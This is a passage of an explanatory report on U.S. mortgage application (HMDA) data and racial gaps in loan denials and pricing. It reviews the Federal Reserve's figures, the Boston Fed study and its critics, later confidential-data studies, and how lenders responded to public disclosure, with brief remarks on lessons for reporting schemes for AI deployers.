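The first national application records, for 1990, came out in late 1991. They covered about 5.3 million applications at more than 9,000 lenders. The Federal Reserve's analysis, which appears in American Banker's *Excerpts from Fed study on bias in home lending*, includes these refusal rates for conventional home-purchase loans, meaning those without government backing:

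| Applicants | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incomes | 14.4% | 33.9% | 21.4% | 12.9% |
| Lowest income group | 23.1% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 17.2% |
| Highest income group | 8.5% | 21.4% | 15.8% | 11.2% |

Lenders refused Black applicants in the highest income group almost as often as white applicants in the lowest. Income differences therefore explained little of the racial gap in refusal rates, but the data included no other financial information about applicants.

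*Home Mortgage Lending by the Numbers* (Avery, Beeson and Sniderman, 1993) summarises the Federal Reserve's findings as showing that, in both 1990 and 1991, lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants roughly twice as often as white applicants. For the conventional loans in the table, lenders refused Black applicants about 2.4 times as often as white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about 1.5 times as often. Across cities, the ratio for Black applicants ranged from about 1.5 to 3.5.

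A longer series in the National Consumer Law Center's *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race, Ethnicity, Sex, and National Origin* (2025) shows that the ratio of Black to white denial rates has changed little since. Lenders denied 36.5 percent of Black applicants and 20.1 percent of white applicants in 2004. The rates rose to 49.4 and 26.6 percent in 2008, during the financial crisis, and fell to 30.3 and 15.8 percent by 2017, but the Black rate stayed between 1.7 and 2.0 times the white rate throughout. For 2020, National Mortgage Professional's *Racial Gaps In Mortgage Denials Persist Despite Industry Progress* gives rates of 27.1 and 13.6 percent, a ratio of 2.0.

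In 2024 lenders refused 19 percent of Black homebuyers and about 11 percent of all homebuyers, according to a study by the loan marketplace LendingTree, described in Mortgage Professional America's *Black Americans still face higher mortgage denial rates, study finds*. The ratio of 1.7 is not directly comparable with the earlier ratios because the figure for all homebuyers includes Black applicants, which makes the gap look smaller than a comparison with white applicants would.

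The mortgage data company iEmergent found that refusal rates had fallen modestly in the 2025 data, the latest available. It also found that about 40 percent of applications from white borrowers and more than half of those from Black borrowers still ended without a loan. These figures include withdrawals and incomplete applications as well as refusals.

An analyst who counts only refusals will miss applications that were never completed. Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, used HMDA records of more than 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024. After adjusting for characteristics of the applicant, loan, lender and neighborhood, they found that Black borrowers were 41 percent more likely than white borrowers to have an incomplete application. The records don't show whether those applicants gave up for their own reasons or got less help with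 the paperwork.

### How analysts detect redlining

Refusal rates are also a poor way to compare lenders. Suppose one lender advertises in Black neighborhoods, receives 500 applications from Black customers and refuses 30 percent of them. Another doesn't advertise there, receives 50 and refuses 10 percent. If both refuse 10 percent of white applicants, the first lender's refusal rate is three times as high for Black applicants as for white applicants, while the second's is the same for both. The second lender therefore looks fairer, even though it approved 45 Black applicants and the first approved 350.

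Avery and colleagues found this problem in the 1990 data, in which about 40 percent of lenders reported no applications from the minority groups studied. Differences among lenders in the share of loans going to minority borrowers came overwhelmingly from who applied rather than from lenders' decisions on those applications.

Redlining screens, such as the one Bunting ran, therefore compare where a lender's applications come from with the pattern at its peers. If the peers get 12 percent of their applications from mostly Black or Hispanic tracts, a lender with 2,000 applications should have about 240 from those tracts, give or take about 15 for chance. If it has only 60, chance is not a believable explanation. Bankers in Atlanta blamed a lack of demand in such neighborhoods, but that explanation is not believable here either, because other lenders found customers there.

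In 2016 the Justice Department sued two Ohio lenders for redlining. In its complaint, *United States of America v. Union Savings Bank, and Guardian Savings Bank* (2016), the department accused them of structuring their business from 2010 through 2014 to avoid serving the credit needs of majority-Black neighborhoods, and of discouraging people there from applying. The banks agreed to a $9 million settlement covering communities in Ohio and Indiana, according to the department's *Justice Department Reaches Settlement with Ohio-Based Banks to Resolve Allegations of Lending*.

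Comparing a lender with its peers can also suggest why it attracts few applicants from a neighborhood. In 1989, according to the Decatur complaint, two kinds of government-backed loan made up 48 percent of all lenders' loans in Atlanta's mostly Black tracts, but less than 7 percent of Decatur's own loans across the Atlanta area. The two figures are not exactly comparable because Decatur's includes refinancing and the market figure does not. The complaint also alleged that Decatur rarely advertised these loans.

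A peer comparison can't detect a practice that all the peers share. Among the 13 lenders in Dedman's ranking that were not Black-owned, the median lender lent four times as much in white areas as in comparable Black areas. A regulator who used those lenders as the standard would have considered a 4-to-1 ratio normal. Lenders also differ in their branches and products, so a low share of applications may have an innocent explanation that can only be found outside the data.

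### Expensive loans that counted as approvals

The most serious gap in the records concerned subprime loans, which carry higher prices and are meant for borrowers with weaker credit. HMDA data did not include loan prices before 2004. If a lender gave an expensive loan to someone who qualified for an ordinary one, the records showed the approval but not the higher price.

The imagined bank from the first section refuses 100 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants. Suppose it opens a subprime division that accepts 100 of the Black applicants it used to refuse. The division also lends to 200 Black applicants who would have qualified for ordinary loans, and charges them more. Both groups now have a refusal rate of 10 percent, so the bank's record looks better even though those 200 people are worse off.

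Consumer advocates had a similar worry as subprime lending grew. The Consumer Mortgage Coalition, a trade association of national lenders, included a history of HMDA by two of its lawyers in its 2006 written testimony to the U.S. Congress. The lawyers wrote that lenders had responded to the 1990s data partly by offering more kinds of loan, so they turned fewer people away outright and refusal figures became less meaningful. There is a small hint of the same problem in NCLC's later figures, where the ratio of Black to white refusal rates between 2004 and 2017 was lowest in 2006, near the height of the subprime boom.

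Even after the records began to include loan prices, the prices were hard to interpret. Lenders reported them only for loans above a fixed margin over Treasury rates, and the coalition pointed out that the share of loans above that threshold was expected to rise between 2004 and 2005 because interest rates had changed. Federal regulators agreed that this increase did not reflect a change in lenders' practices, but a newspaper comparing the two years could easily have assumed that it did.

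The delay in publishing the data made matters worse. On the schedule Fishbein and Essene describe, individual lenders released their data from the end of March, and the combined national files followed each September. Analysts would have gotten the first national file with prices in September 2005 and the second in September 2006, the year before subprime lending collapsed. An overpriced loan made in January 2005 would not have appeared in the national file for about 20 months.

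The register does not cover repayment, so even a prompt release would have left out the harm that mattered most. An analyst could see where expensive loans were going, but not whether the payments later jumped, the borrower fell behind or the lender foreclosed.

### What the Countrywide and Wells Fargo files added

The two largest lending discrimination settlements of the period show what HMDA data could contribute to such cases. In December 2011 Countrywide, by then owned by Bank of America, agreed to pay $335 million. The Justice Department alleged that from 2004 to 2008 the lender had charged more than 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers higher fees and rates than white borrowers with similar credit, and had placed more than 10,000 of them in subprime loans when similar white borrowers received ordinary ones. In July 2012 Wells Fargo agreed to provide about $175 million to settle similar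 claims involving more than 30,000 borrowers, most of whom had used independent mortgage brokers. Neither lender admitted discrimination in its settlement.

The HMDA records of those years could show that a lender's Black and Hispanic borrowers were more likely than its white borrowers to have a high-priced loan. The Federal Reserve looked for gaps of this kind in the 2004 data and flagged about 200 lenders, whose regulators asked them for explanations. But the records did not include credit scores, itemised fees or whether a loan was subprime. The Justice Department needed the companies' own loan data to argue that borrowers with similar credit had paid different prices. It also used internal documents to allege that Countrywide had known about the disparities and failed to stop them, which outcome data could not have established.

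Even an analyst who knew where to look could not have found some of the overcharges in HMDA data. An extra $500 in fees on a $200,000 mortgage over 30 years raises its annual rate by only about 0.02 percentage points. The lender would not have had to report any price for the loan unless it was already close to the reporting threshold of three points above Treasury rates. The overcharges were small for each borrower but large in total. Outcome data should be good for finding that pattern, but lenders did not have to report fees on the 2004 form.

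The cases also took a long time. Countrywide settled more than six years after its first price data became public, and Bank of America had bought the company by then. Investigators recovered money for past borrowers, but far too late to change how Countrywide lent during the boom.

### People who never applied

Selection, which the previous section illustrated with invented figures, was a practical problem from the start. Real estate brokers in Atlanta's Black neighborhoods told Dedman that they often didn't send buyers to banks, because the banks had been unresponsive and did not seek their business. According to the complaint, Decatur's sales staff mainly visited agencies that white people owned and ran. Black applicants accounted for about 6 percent of Decatur's 24,300 applications from 1985 through 1990. The files could show how Decatur treated those applicants, but they left out buyers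 whose brokers had never suggested the bank.

A redlining screen recovers some of this missing information, because a shortage of applications from a neighborhood can suggest that the lender discouraged people there from applying. It works only when the discouragement varies by neighborhood. A lender that discourages Black customers but welcomes white customers from the same tracts could have a normal share of applications from each tract and pass the screen. An analyst would have to compare applicants' race within each neighborhood, and even an unusual result would not show what staff had said to the people who left without applying.

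### The lenders' objection to raw gaps

Lenders have objected since the first national release that raw gaps mislead. *Data shed little light on causes*, a banking-industry response to the 1990 data in American Banker, argued that lenders also consider the down payment, credit history, total debt and job stability, none of which appeared in the records. By 2006 the argument was about prices. The Consumer Mortgage Coalition wanted analysts to ask whether minority borrowers paid more than white borrowers in a similar position for the same product. It also criticised advocacy groups for studying lenders as though they all had the same credit standards.

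The objection is correct that the data cannot prove discrimination. The Federal Reserve had already warned, when it released the 1990 figures, that nobody could determine from HMDA data alone whether lenders were treating applicants fairly. It recommended using the data to raise questions and choose what to investigate. The 1991 industry response also accepted this use and even welcomed more carefully targeted examinations. A raw gap is useful for screening if discrimination is more likely at the lenders it flags than at the rest.

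The newer data have also weakened the claim that applicants' finances fully explain the racial gap in mortgage refusals. National Mortgage Professional reports that lenders cited debt for 33 percent of the Black applicants they refused, compared with about 25 percent of all refused applicants. But *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, an analysis of more than 30 million applications from 2018 to 2024, still finds Black applicants 7.8 percentage points more likely to be refused after adjusting for the lender and the financial information in the public file. That file has no credit scores, so differences in those scores could still explain the remaining gap.

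HMDA data is more useful as a screen to regulators than to the public. An examiner who finds a large gap can look for an explanation in the loan files, as in the case Calem and Longhofer described. A newspaper or community group usually can't investigate further, so the public learns which lender looks bad but may never hear whether anyone found a good explanation.

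## Studies that added the missing information

Since 1992, economists have tested the lenders' objection to raw gaps several times by collecting the financial facts missing from HMDA data. The gap between Black and white applicants has shrunk whenever they added more of what lenders knew. It has not disappeared, and economists disagree about what the remaining gap means.

### The Boston Fed study

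In 1989 researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that, after adjusting for income, wealth and other factors, the city's Black neighborhoods had 24 percent fewer mortgages per owner-occupied home than its white ones. They couldn't tell how much of the gap was due to lenders and how much to buyers, sellers and real estate agents. The 1990 application records showed lenders' decisions separately. Boston lenders had refused high-income minority applicants more often than low-income white applicants, but the records didn't show whether the applicants' finances explained the difference.

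The bank therefore asked lenders for the missing facts (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, 1992). It wrote to the 131 lenders that had received at least 25 mortgage applications, sending each its own HMDA register with 38 extra columns. The researchers chose the columns after asking lenders, underwriters and examiners what mattered. They sought data on nearly every Black and Hispanic applicant of 1990 and on a random sample of 3,300 white applicants. For the sixteen lenders that kept track, the work averaged about an hour and $30 per loan, or roughly $135,000 for the whole survey. The survey also exposed mistakes in the original filings, including those of a suburban bank that had recorded 51 white applicants as Hispanic.

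The final sample held 3,062 applications for conventional home-purchase loans. Lenders had refused 10.3 percent of the 2,340 white applicants and 28.1 percent of the 722 Black and Hispanic applicants, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. To see how much of this the new facts explained, the researchers fitted a logit regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + c × minority

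Here p is an applicant's probability of refusal, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of refusal. Each x is a fact about the application, such as debt payments as a share of income, late payments or the size of the loan against the home's value. Each b is the weight lenders in effect gave that fact. The variable in the last term is 1 for Black and Hispanic applicants and 0 for white applicants. If lenders ignored race and the x's covered everything else that mattered, c would be close to zero. The estimate of c was 0.68, five times its standard error.

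A value of 0.68 roughly doubles the odds of refusal. It would raise a 2 percent risk to about 4 percent, and a 50 percent risk to about 66 percent. When the researchers averaged this effect over the finances of white applicants, minority status raised refusals by 56 percent, which they round to 60. The ratio of minority to white refusal rates was 2.7 to 1 in the raw data and about 1.6 to 1 after this adjustment.

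A second method gave a similar answer. The researchers fitted the model to white applicants alone and used it to predict how many Black and Hispanic applicants lenders would have refused under the same treatment. The model predicted 20.2 percent, but lenders refused 28.1 percent. Finances, property and neighborhood thus account for 9.9 points of the 17.8-point raw gap. The remaining 7.9 points represent about 57 of the 722 Black and Hispanic applicants.

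The same data show how little the original HMDA fields could say about credit risk:

| Debt payments as a share of income | Actual refusal rate | Predicted from the original HMDA fields | Predicted with the added facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% or less | 9.9% | 14.0% | 10.6% |
| 36% to 40% | 14.4% | 15.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 40% | 38.8% | 16.2% | 32.3% |

With only race, sex, income and loan amount, the model could barely tell a heavily indebted applicant from any other.

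Munnell and colleagues also suggest that the residual gap arose because lenders were readier to overlook a flaw, such as a high debt ratio or a late payment, when the applicant was white. More than four in five applicants had at least one such flaw. Lenders approved 97 percent of minority applicants who had none, so they were not turning away flawless applications because of race.

This makes discrimination hard to find in the files of a single bank. Nearly every refused applicant has some flaw that would justify the refusal, and the refused minority applicants in Boston had weaker finances, on the whole, than the refused white applicants. In the examination that Calem and Longhofer describe, the examiners finished by reading the files of all the refused applicants, and they found acceptable reasons. If the Boston account is right, they would probably have found such reasons whether or not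 the bank discriminated. It is more informative to compare refused applicants with approved applicants who had the same flaws, but most banks have too few minority applicants to show a clear pattern.

### The critics and the reply

The study drew heavy criticism, and two members of the Boston team, Browne and Tootell, published a long reply in 1995. The objection the press repeated most was about default. The journalists Peter Brimelow and Leslie Spencer pointed out that foreclosure rates were similar in Boston's white and minority neighborhoods, and took this as evidence against discrimination. Their argument is a form of Becker's outcome test, which has the infra-marginality problem already described. The foreclosure data were also unsuitable because they covered neighborhoods rather than borrowers and included landlords' properties, and more than half of the minority applicants in the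 study planned to buy in mostly white areas.

Other critics looked for omitted variables. Most of the variables they suggested, such as cosigners, gifts toward the down payment and liquid assets, were already in the survey and made no difference to the race effect. The harder case was a question that asked lenders whether the applicant's credit history had met their own guidelines. Adding the answer to the model lowers c from 0.62 to 0.47. (The reply uses a slightly different version of the model, so c starts lower.) Browne and Tootell reject this control because lenders answered the question after making their decisions. Lenders reported that some refused applicants with almost no recorded credit problems had failed the guidelines, and the answers depended strongly on race even after adjustment for the applicants' finances. If a lender's judgment of credit was biased, adjusting for it would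 hide the bias.

The charge of data errors often depended on what counted as an error. Stan Liebowitz, an economist, counted as an error every application for a loan above 80 percent of the home's value that lacked mortgage insurance, because Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, generally required insurance on such loans. But lenders had refused 40 percent of these applications and kept the loans from another 40 percent themselves, and Fannie Mae's rule didn't apply to loans they kept. David Horne had notes from bank examiners who had reopened some of the loan files. His corrections to the data lower c only from 0.62 to 0.55. Horne also argued that two lenders with active minority outreach produced the result. Without them c is 0.44, which is still statistically significant.

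The result depends on a small number of cases. Researchers at the consultancy Abt Associates found that removing about 20 applications, mostly from minority applicants who were refused, would make the race effect statistically insignificant. Browne and Tootell answer that these applicants were the most likely victims of discrimination, because lenders refused them despite their good finances. That is a fair reply, because nobody would expect an effect to survive removing the cases that show it most clearly. Still, if only about 57 refusals are in question, a few dozen misread files could matter a good deal.

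The most technical criticism was about the form of the model. Yezer, Phillips and Trost argued that a mortgage application is a negotiation. An applicant who learns that a refusal is likely may offer a larger down payment, so the size of the loan partly depends on the decision it is supposed to explain, which could distort the estimate for race. Browne and Tootell doubted that many buyers could afford a larger down payment, since recent home buyers nationwide had median liquid assets of only $1,036. They also fixed the weight on loan size at about half, and then about 1.4 times, its estimated value, and the race effect stayed between 0.62 and 0.70.

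Stephen Ross and John Yinger reexamined the dispute in *The Color of Credit* (2002), using the Boston data. They concluded that data errors, omitted variables and negotiated loan terms did not account for the gap. They were less sure about differences between lenders. Munnell and colleagues' model allowed for some lenders being stricter overall than others, but it gave each fact in an application the same weight at all 131 lenders. If lenders had legitimate reasons to weigh the facts differently, part of the race effect could reflect which lenders minority applicants applied to.

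### Nine million applications

No one could repeat the Boston study on a national scale for almost thirty years, until the expanded HMDA form of 2018 added credit scores and software recommendations. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses the confidential version of the data for 2018 and 2019. Its main sample has nearly nine million applications for 30-year, fixed-rate loans.

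The software recommendations are useful because the systems of Fannie Mae, its counterpart Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) are not allowed to use race or stand-ins for it such as postal code. If lenders always followed the software, any racial gap in refusals would come from the other facts in the application, but lenders often depart from it. The table shows the gap in refusal rates relative to white applicants, in percentage points.

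| Applicants | No adjustment | After the software's recommendation | After credit score, debts, loan size, lender and other factors as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 9.1 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Hispanic | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Asian | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The average credit score was 685 for Black applicants and 726 for white applicants, which explains much of the first row. Asian applicants averaged 738, so lenders should have refused them less often than white applicants. The raw gap between Asian and white applicants therefore understated the difference in how lenders treated similar people.

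The comparable unexplained gap in the Boston study was about 8 percentage points. Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the fall to better compliance with fair-lending law rather than to differences in method. Automated underwriting has also spread since 1990, leaving less room for the discretion that Munnell and colleagues blamed. A comparison between one city in 1990 and the whole country in 2018 can't separate these explanations.

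Bhutta and colleagues then ask whether discrimination accounts for even the last 2 points. They first compare the software's recommendations for applicants who look the same in the HMDA data. The rate of negative recommendations is 1.5 points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants. The software can't use race, so this difference must come from information that HMDA lacks, such as savings. The difference is close to zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so savings and similar information that the software uses can't explain much of their residual gaps.

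The researchers next compared lenders. Some lenders impose rules, called overlays, that are tougher than the software's. The researchers measured each large lender's strictness by how often it refused white applicants with given finances, so that its treatment of minority applicants could not affect the measure. If minority applicants are weaker on facts missing from the data, the strict lenders should show the largest residual gaps, and they do. Among the 100 largest lenders, the correlation between strictness and the residual gap is 0.63 for Black applicants. The gap averages 3.8 points at the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 points at the most lenient third. Strict lenders' borrowers also fell behind on payments less often than their recorded finances would predict, which suggests that these lenders were screening for real risks.

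This is good evidence that unmeasured risk plays some part, but not of how large a part. A strict lender may also examine applications more closely by hand and find more flaws, and Munnell and colleagues thought bias entered when lenders decided which flaws to forgive. Larger gaps at strict lenders are therefore consistent with both unmeasured risk and bias. In the published version, Bhutta and colleagues (2025) keep the cautious wording that unobserved factors "at least partially explain" the residual.

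At online "fintech" lenders, where applicants have little or no personal contact with staff, the residual gap for Black applicants was 1.9 points wider than at other lenders. Bhutta and colleagues take this as a sign that biased human judgment doesn't explain the residual gap. It is also a reason not to assume that automation will close the gap by reducing human contact, as many people hope.

### What the public file alone would have suggested

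Bhutta and colleagues also show that an analyst with less information would have found a larger gap between Black and white applicants. In a wider sample that includes applications without a software recommendation, the raw gap is 11.6 points. Adjusting for the fields that existed before 2018 reduces it only to 8.4. Adding credit scores reduces it to 5.0, adding debts and the size of the loan relative to the home's value reduces it to 3.2, and comparing applicants at the same lender reduces it to 2.7.

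Without credit scores, the public still can't reproduce most of that reduction in the gap. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, which uses only the public file, explains at most 41 percent of the raw difference and leaves the 7.8-point gap mentioned earlier. The two studies cover different years and loans, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but a newspaper working carefully with the public file could easily report an unexplained gap almost three times as large as the one in the confidential data.

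The public figures nevertheless prompted this research. The Boston Fed began its survey because the 1990 release had caused an argument that its data could not settle, and it used the HMDA registers as both its list of applicants and its questionnaire. Voluntary collection on that scale proved hard to repeat. By mid-1995, despite many calls for similar work in other cities, Browne and Tootell knew of only one somewhat similar study. National answers came after the law made lenders report the missing facts every year. A reporting scheme for AI deployers could likewise publish rates and keep a fuller confidential file that a regulator or an approved researcher could use to find out what explains them.

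Even with the full file, the answer depends on the type of loan. In *Did Minority Applicants Experience Worse Lending Outcomes in the Mortgage Market?*, Popick (2022), an economist at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, analysed the confidential data for 2020. The first two columns of figures show gaps in refusal rates relative to white applicants.

| Home-purchase loans | Raw gap | After adjustment | Share explained |
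|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, Black applicants | 7.8 points | 1.9 points | 76% |
| Conventional, Hispanic applicants | 4.2 points | 1.3 points | 68% |
| FHA-insured, Black applicants | 6.7 points | 4.4 points | 34% |
| FHA-insured, Hispanic applicants | 3.5 points | 3.0 points | 14% |

FHA loans mainly serve people with small down payments and lower credit scores. Popick suggests that the adjustment explains less for these loans because the applicants are more alike. The median credit score was 664 for Black FHA applicants and 673 for white ones, compared with 734 and 766 for conventional loans. Lenders still refused the groups at quite different rates. Popick estimates that lenders would have approved nearly 13,000 more Black and Hispanic FHA applicants in 2020 if they had treated them as they treated white applicants.

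For FHA purchase loans in 2018 and 2019, Bhutta and colleagues estimated a residual of 2.3 points for Black applicants, about half of Popick's figure. They compared applicants at the same lender and accounted for the software's recommendation, whereas Popick adjusted only for general lender features, such as size. If Black applicants more often go to lenders that refuse many people of every race, Popick's method includes the resulting difference in the gap and theirs does not. Popick's estimate is therefore closer to what borrowers experience in the market, while theirs is better for deciding whether a particular lender treats its own applicants unequally.

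### Prices and discount points

There is a similar dispute about loan prices, though the differences are smaller. In a 2019 working paper, *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Robert Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more interest than comparable white borrowers on home-purchase loans and 3.6 more on refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 7.9 basis points cost about $200 in the first year of a $250,000 loan. The study used loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bear the risk of default and charge lenders for it according to a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. A higher rate within one cell of the grid therefore can't be compensation for a higher risk of default.

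Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo objected that the interest rate is only part of the price. A borrower can pay discount points, an upfront fee that lowers the rate, so someone who pays no points will have a higher rate but may not pay more overall. According to Popick's summary of their work on FHA loans from 2014 and 2015, interest rates were 3 basis points higher for Black borrowers and 2 basis points higher for Hispanic borrowers than for white borrowers, but both groups were less likely to pay points, and fees did not differ. An analyst who had only the interest rates could have mistaken a different choice of loan for an overcharge.

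The expanded HMDA form, which includes points and fees, has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. In the 2018 and 2019 data, Bhutta and colleagues found gaps of 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers, plus about $50 and $100 in extra fees on a $250,000 loan. Popick modeled rates, points, lender credits and other costs together and found gaps of 6.1 and 6.4 basis points on conventional purchase loans in 2020. On a $200,000 loan kept for 30 years, Popick puts the total extra cost at $1,583 for Black borrowers and $1,725 for Hispanic borrowers. Most people sell or refinance sooner, so the typical cost would be lower. The records also don't show which combinations of rate and points the lender offered, so a borrower who paid no points may have chosen that option or may have seen no other.

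### The reasons lenders gave

*The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials* (Ky and Lim, 2022), a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis study of confidential data on conventional purchase loans, found that Black applicants were about twice as likely to be denied as similar white applicants. In interviews, lenders and underwriters offered two main explanations: credit and employment histories that the data lack, and loan officers who gave applicants of color too little help with paperwork. *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don't explain racial disparities* (Horowitz, Ky and Starling, 2024) checked these explanations against the reasons for denial that lenders reported on the expanded HMDA form.

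The stated reasons gave little support to the first explanation. Among refused applicants with similar finances, lenders cited credit history 11.6 percent more often for Black applicants than for white ones, which is small compared with a doubled refusal rate. They cited employment history less often for Black applicants than for any other group. They also cited debt more often for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same recorded debt ratio.

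Two findings on paperwork that seem to conflict can both be right, because they use different denominators. Horowitz and colleagues found that, among refused applicants, lenders were no more likely to cite incomplete applications for Black, Hispanic or Asian applicants than for white ones. Bhutta and colleagues found that incomplete applications and unverified information accounted for a substantial share of the residual gap. Suppose a lender refuses 10 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 similar Black applicants, and one refusal in five in each group is for an incomplete file. That reason is equally common among refused applicants in both groups, but it affects two of the 100 white applicants and four of the 100 Black applicants.

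A survey of people who obtained mortgages adds some support for the idea of unequal service. Bhutta and colleagues found that Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to report having to redo paperwork because of processing delays. A lender could accurately record a file as incomplete even if its own poor service was the reason.

The reason codes are limited as evidence because a lender that discriminates is unlikely to report it, and vague entries are common. "Other" appeared on 15.5 percent of refusals in the Minneapolis data. More than a quarter of the explanations given with it used words such as "credit", "terms" and "requested", often in a stock sentence saying that the lender does not grant credit on the terms requested. A company that deploys AI could fill in a free-text reason field just as easily, and a language model could write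 a different plausible sentence for every case.

### Why a small residual does not clear the rules

These studies mostly test for disparate treatment. Like the analyst who adjusts for bank A's debt rule in the first section, they assume that lenders' rules are sound. Munnell and colleagues wrote in 1992 that little was known about which facts predicted repayment, so their model described what lenders considered, not what they should consider. Disparate impact concerns the part of the gap between groups that comes from the rules themselves, which the adjustment removes.

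In the 2018 and 2019 data, the automated systems recommended against 14 percent of Black applicants and 5 percent of white applicants. A lender that followed every recommendation would have no residual gap after adjusting for the recommendation, but its raw gap would still be about 9 percentage points, almost the same as the gap lenders produced with human underwriters involved. Whether that gap is justified depends on how well the inputs predict default and whether other inputs would predict it as well with less harm.

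During the years that Bhutta and colleagues studied, for example, Fannie Mae's software did not consider whether applicants had paid their rent on time. Fannie Mae added rent payments in 2021 to help more renters qualify. Renters are more likely to belong to minority groups, so the earlier omission may have kept reliable minority tenants from getting loans that they would have repaid. A residual in the refusal data could not have revealed this, because the software left out rent payments for every applicant.

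Lenders' own overlays raise the same issue. Bhutta and colleagues warn that stricter standards fall more heavily on minority applicants even when lenders apply them evenly, and may not be fully justified where the government carries most of the credit risk. Lower delinquency at strict lenders is evidence for their rules as a whole, but one useful rule could account for it even if another is useless. To test a lender's requirement of six months of savings, for example, a regulator would need repayment records for borrowers who meet it and borrowers who don't. Records for the second group would have to come from other lenders, since this one never lends to them.

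## How lenders changed their conduct and their data

Lenders know that regulators, reporters and advocacy groups study their HMDA figures. A lender that wants better figures can treat applicants better, as Congress hoped. It can also make the figures look better while treating people much as before, or it can report less. Missing entries and unusual clusters are visible in the records, but better treatment is hard to distinguish from the effects of a stronger economy or better-qualified applicants.

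### Whether lenders treated applicants better

Lending to the groups that fair-lending policy is meant to help grew quickly after the first application records came out. Evanoff and Segal found in *CRA and fair lending regulations* that the yearly number of home loans to minority borrowers, and to low- and moderate-income households and neighborhoods, almost doubled between 1990 and 1995. But disclosure was only one of the pressures on banks in those years. The Justice Department was suing lenders, and regulators were tightening enforcement of the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA), a 1977 law under which they rate how well each bank serves its local communities, including the poorer ones. A bad rating can delay or block a merger, and the ratings have been public since 1990.

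The two economists, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, looked for the effect of this pressure. Total mortgage lending grew no faster after 1990 than expected given the economy and interest rates, but lending to low- and moderate-income neighborhoods grew faster than lending elsewhere, particularly from 1992 to 1994. The economists also compared banks with independent mortgage companies, which the CRA does not cover. The last column of this table gives the odds of refusal for Black applicants relative to white applicants, adjusted for income and loan size.

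| Lenders | White applicants refused, 1990 and 1995 | Black applicants refused, 1990 and 1995 | Adjusted odds ratio, 1990 and 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 12%, 11% | 29%, 23% | 2.7, 2.0 |
| Mortgage companies | 10%, 20% | 26%, 26% | 3.1, 1.3 |

Because the ratio fell for both kinds of lender, Evanoff and Segal suggest that regulation may not explain the change at banks. The refusal rates make this less convincing. Banks narrowed the gap by refusing fewer Black applicants. Mortgage companies refused the same share of Black applicants in both years but doubled the share of white applicants they refused, so their ratio fell although Black applicants were no more likely to get a loan. The companies' figures were also checked less than the banks' and were erratic, with the white refusal rate dropping from 26 percent in 1991 to 14 percent a year later.

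The comparison can't isolate the effect of disclosure, because the mortgage companies were filing HMDA reports too. If publishing refusal rates had made lenders more careful, both groups should have improved, but a stronger economy could also have improved both.

Even if regulation caused all the growth in lending in low- and moderate-income neighborhoods from 1993 to 1994, it added about 35,000 loans, or roughly 100 per metropolitan area. According to American Banker's *Was CRA Really Behind Minority Lending Gains?*, supporters and opponents of the rules called Evanoff to say that the article proved them right, but Evanoff agreed with neither. Dan Immergluck of the Woodstock Institute, a community development research group, pointed out that the article's average increase of $8 million a year per metropolitan area could matter a good deal in a small one such as Lima, Ohio.

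A later study, *Does the Community Reinvestment Act Influence Lending?* (Dahl, Evanoff and Spivey, 2000), compared banks with one another instead of with mortgage companies. It tested whether 170 banks whose CRA rating had fallen in the early 1990s increased their low-income mortgage lending in the following year by more than several thousand other banks did. The study controlled for the growth of such lending in each bank's local market, since a bank in a booming city would probably lend more whatever its rating.

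A badly run bank might both earn a downgrade from regulators and lend little the next year, which would make the downgrade look ineffective even if it had increased lending. The researchers therefore estimated each bank's chance of a downgrade from its earlier finances and adjusted the comparison for that chance. They still found no significant increase in low-income lending after a downgrade.

Dahl and colleagues think the banks may have responded by improving their records instead. During those years regulators based the ratings largely on effort and paperwork, such as whether a bank had documented its lending programs and its marketing in poorer areas, so a bank could repair its rating by producing better documents. This makes the result weaker evidence that banks ignore pressure altogether. Also, some of the downgrades were only from "outstanding" to "satisfactory", which might not worry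 a bank much, and one year may be too short to build up a new line of lending.

Regulators replaced the old criteria in 1995. Under the new system, a large bank could earn up to 12 points for its lending, 6 for community investments and 6 for services such as branches. A bank couldn't get a satisfactory rating overall unless its lending was at least "low satisfactory". A regulator of AI deployers would also have to choose whether to grade policies or results. If it grades companies on their written policies, it should expect them to improve those documents, but not necessarily their results.

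### Better figures without better treatment

Evanoff and Segal (1996), in *Strategic responses to bank regulation*, used HMDA data to examine situations in which a bank might gain by improving its public relations and appeasing regulators rather than by following the spirit of the rules. The paper, published in the *Journal of Financial Services Research* in 1997, reported "some evidence consistent with such behavior". This supports treating the behavior as a real possibility, but not as common practice.

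The imagined bank from the first section refuses 200 of its 1,000 Black applicants. Suppose it advertises to Black homeowners with excellent credit, receives 250 more applications and approves them all. Its refusal rate for Black applicants falls from 20 to 16 percent, although it has not changed its decision on any of the original 1,000. If the new customers could easily have borrowed elsewhere, they gained little.

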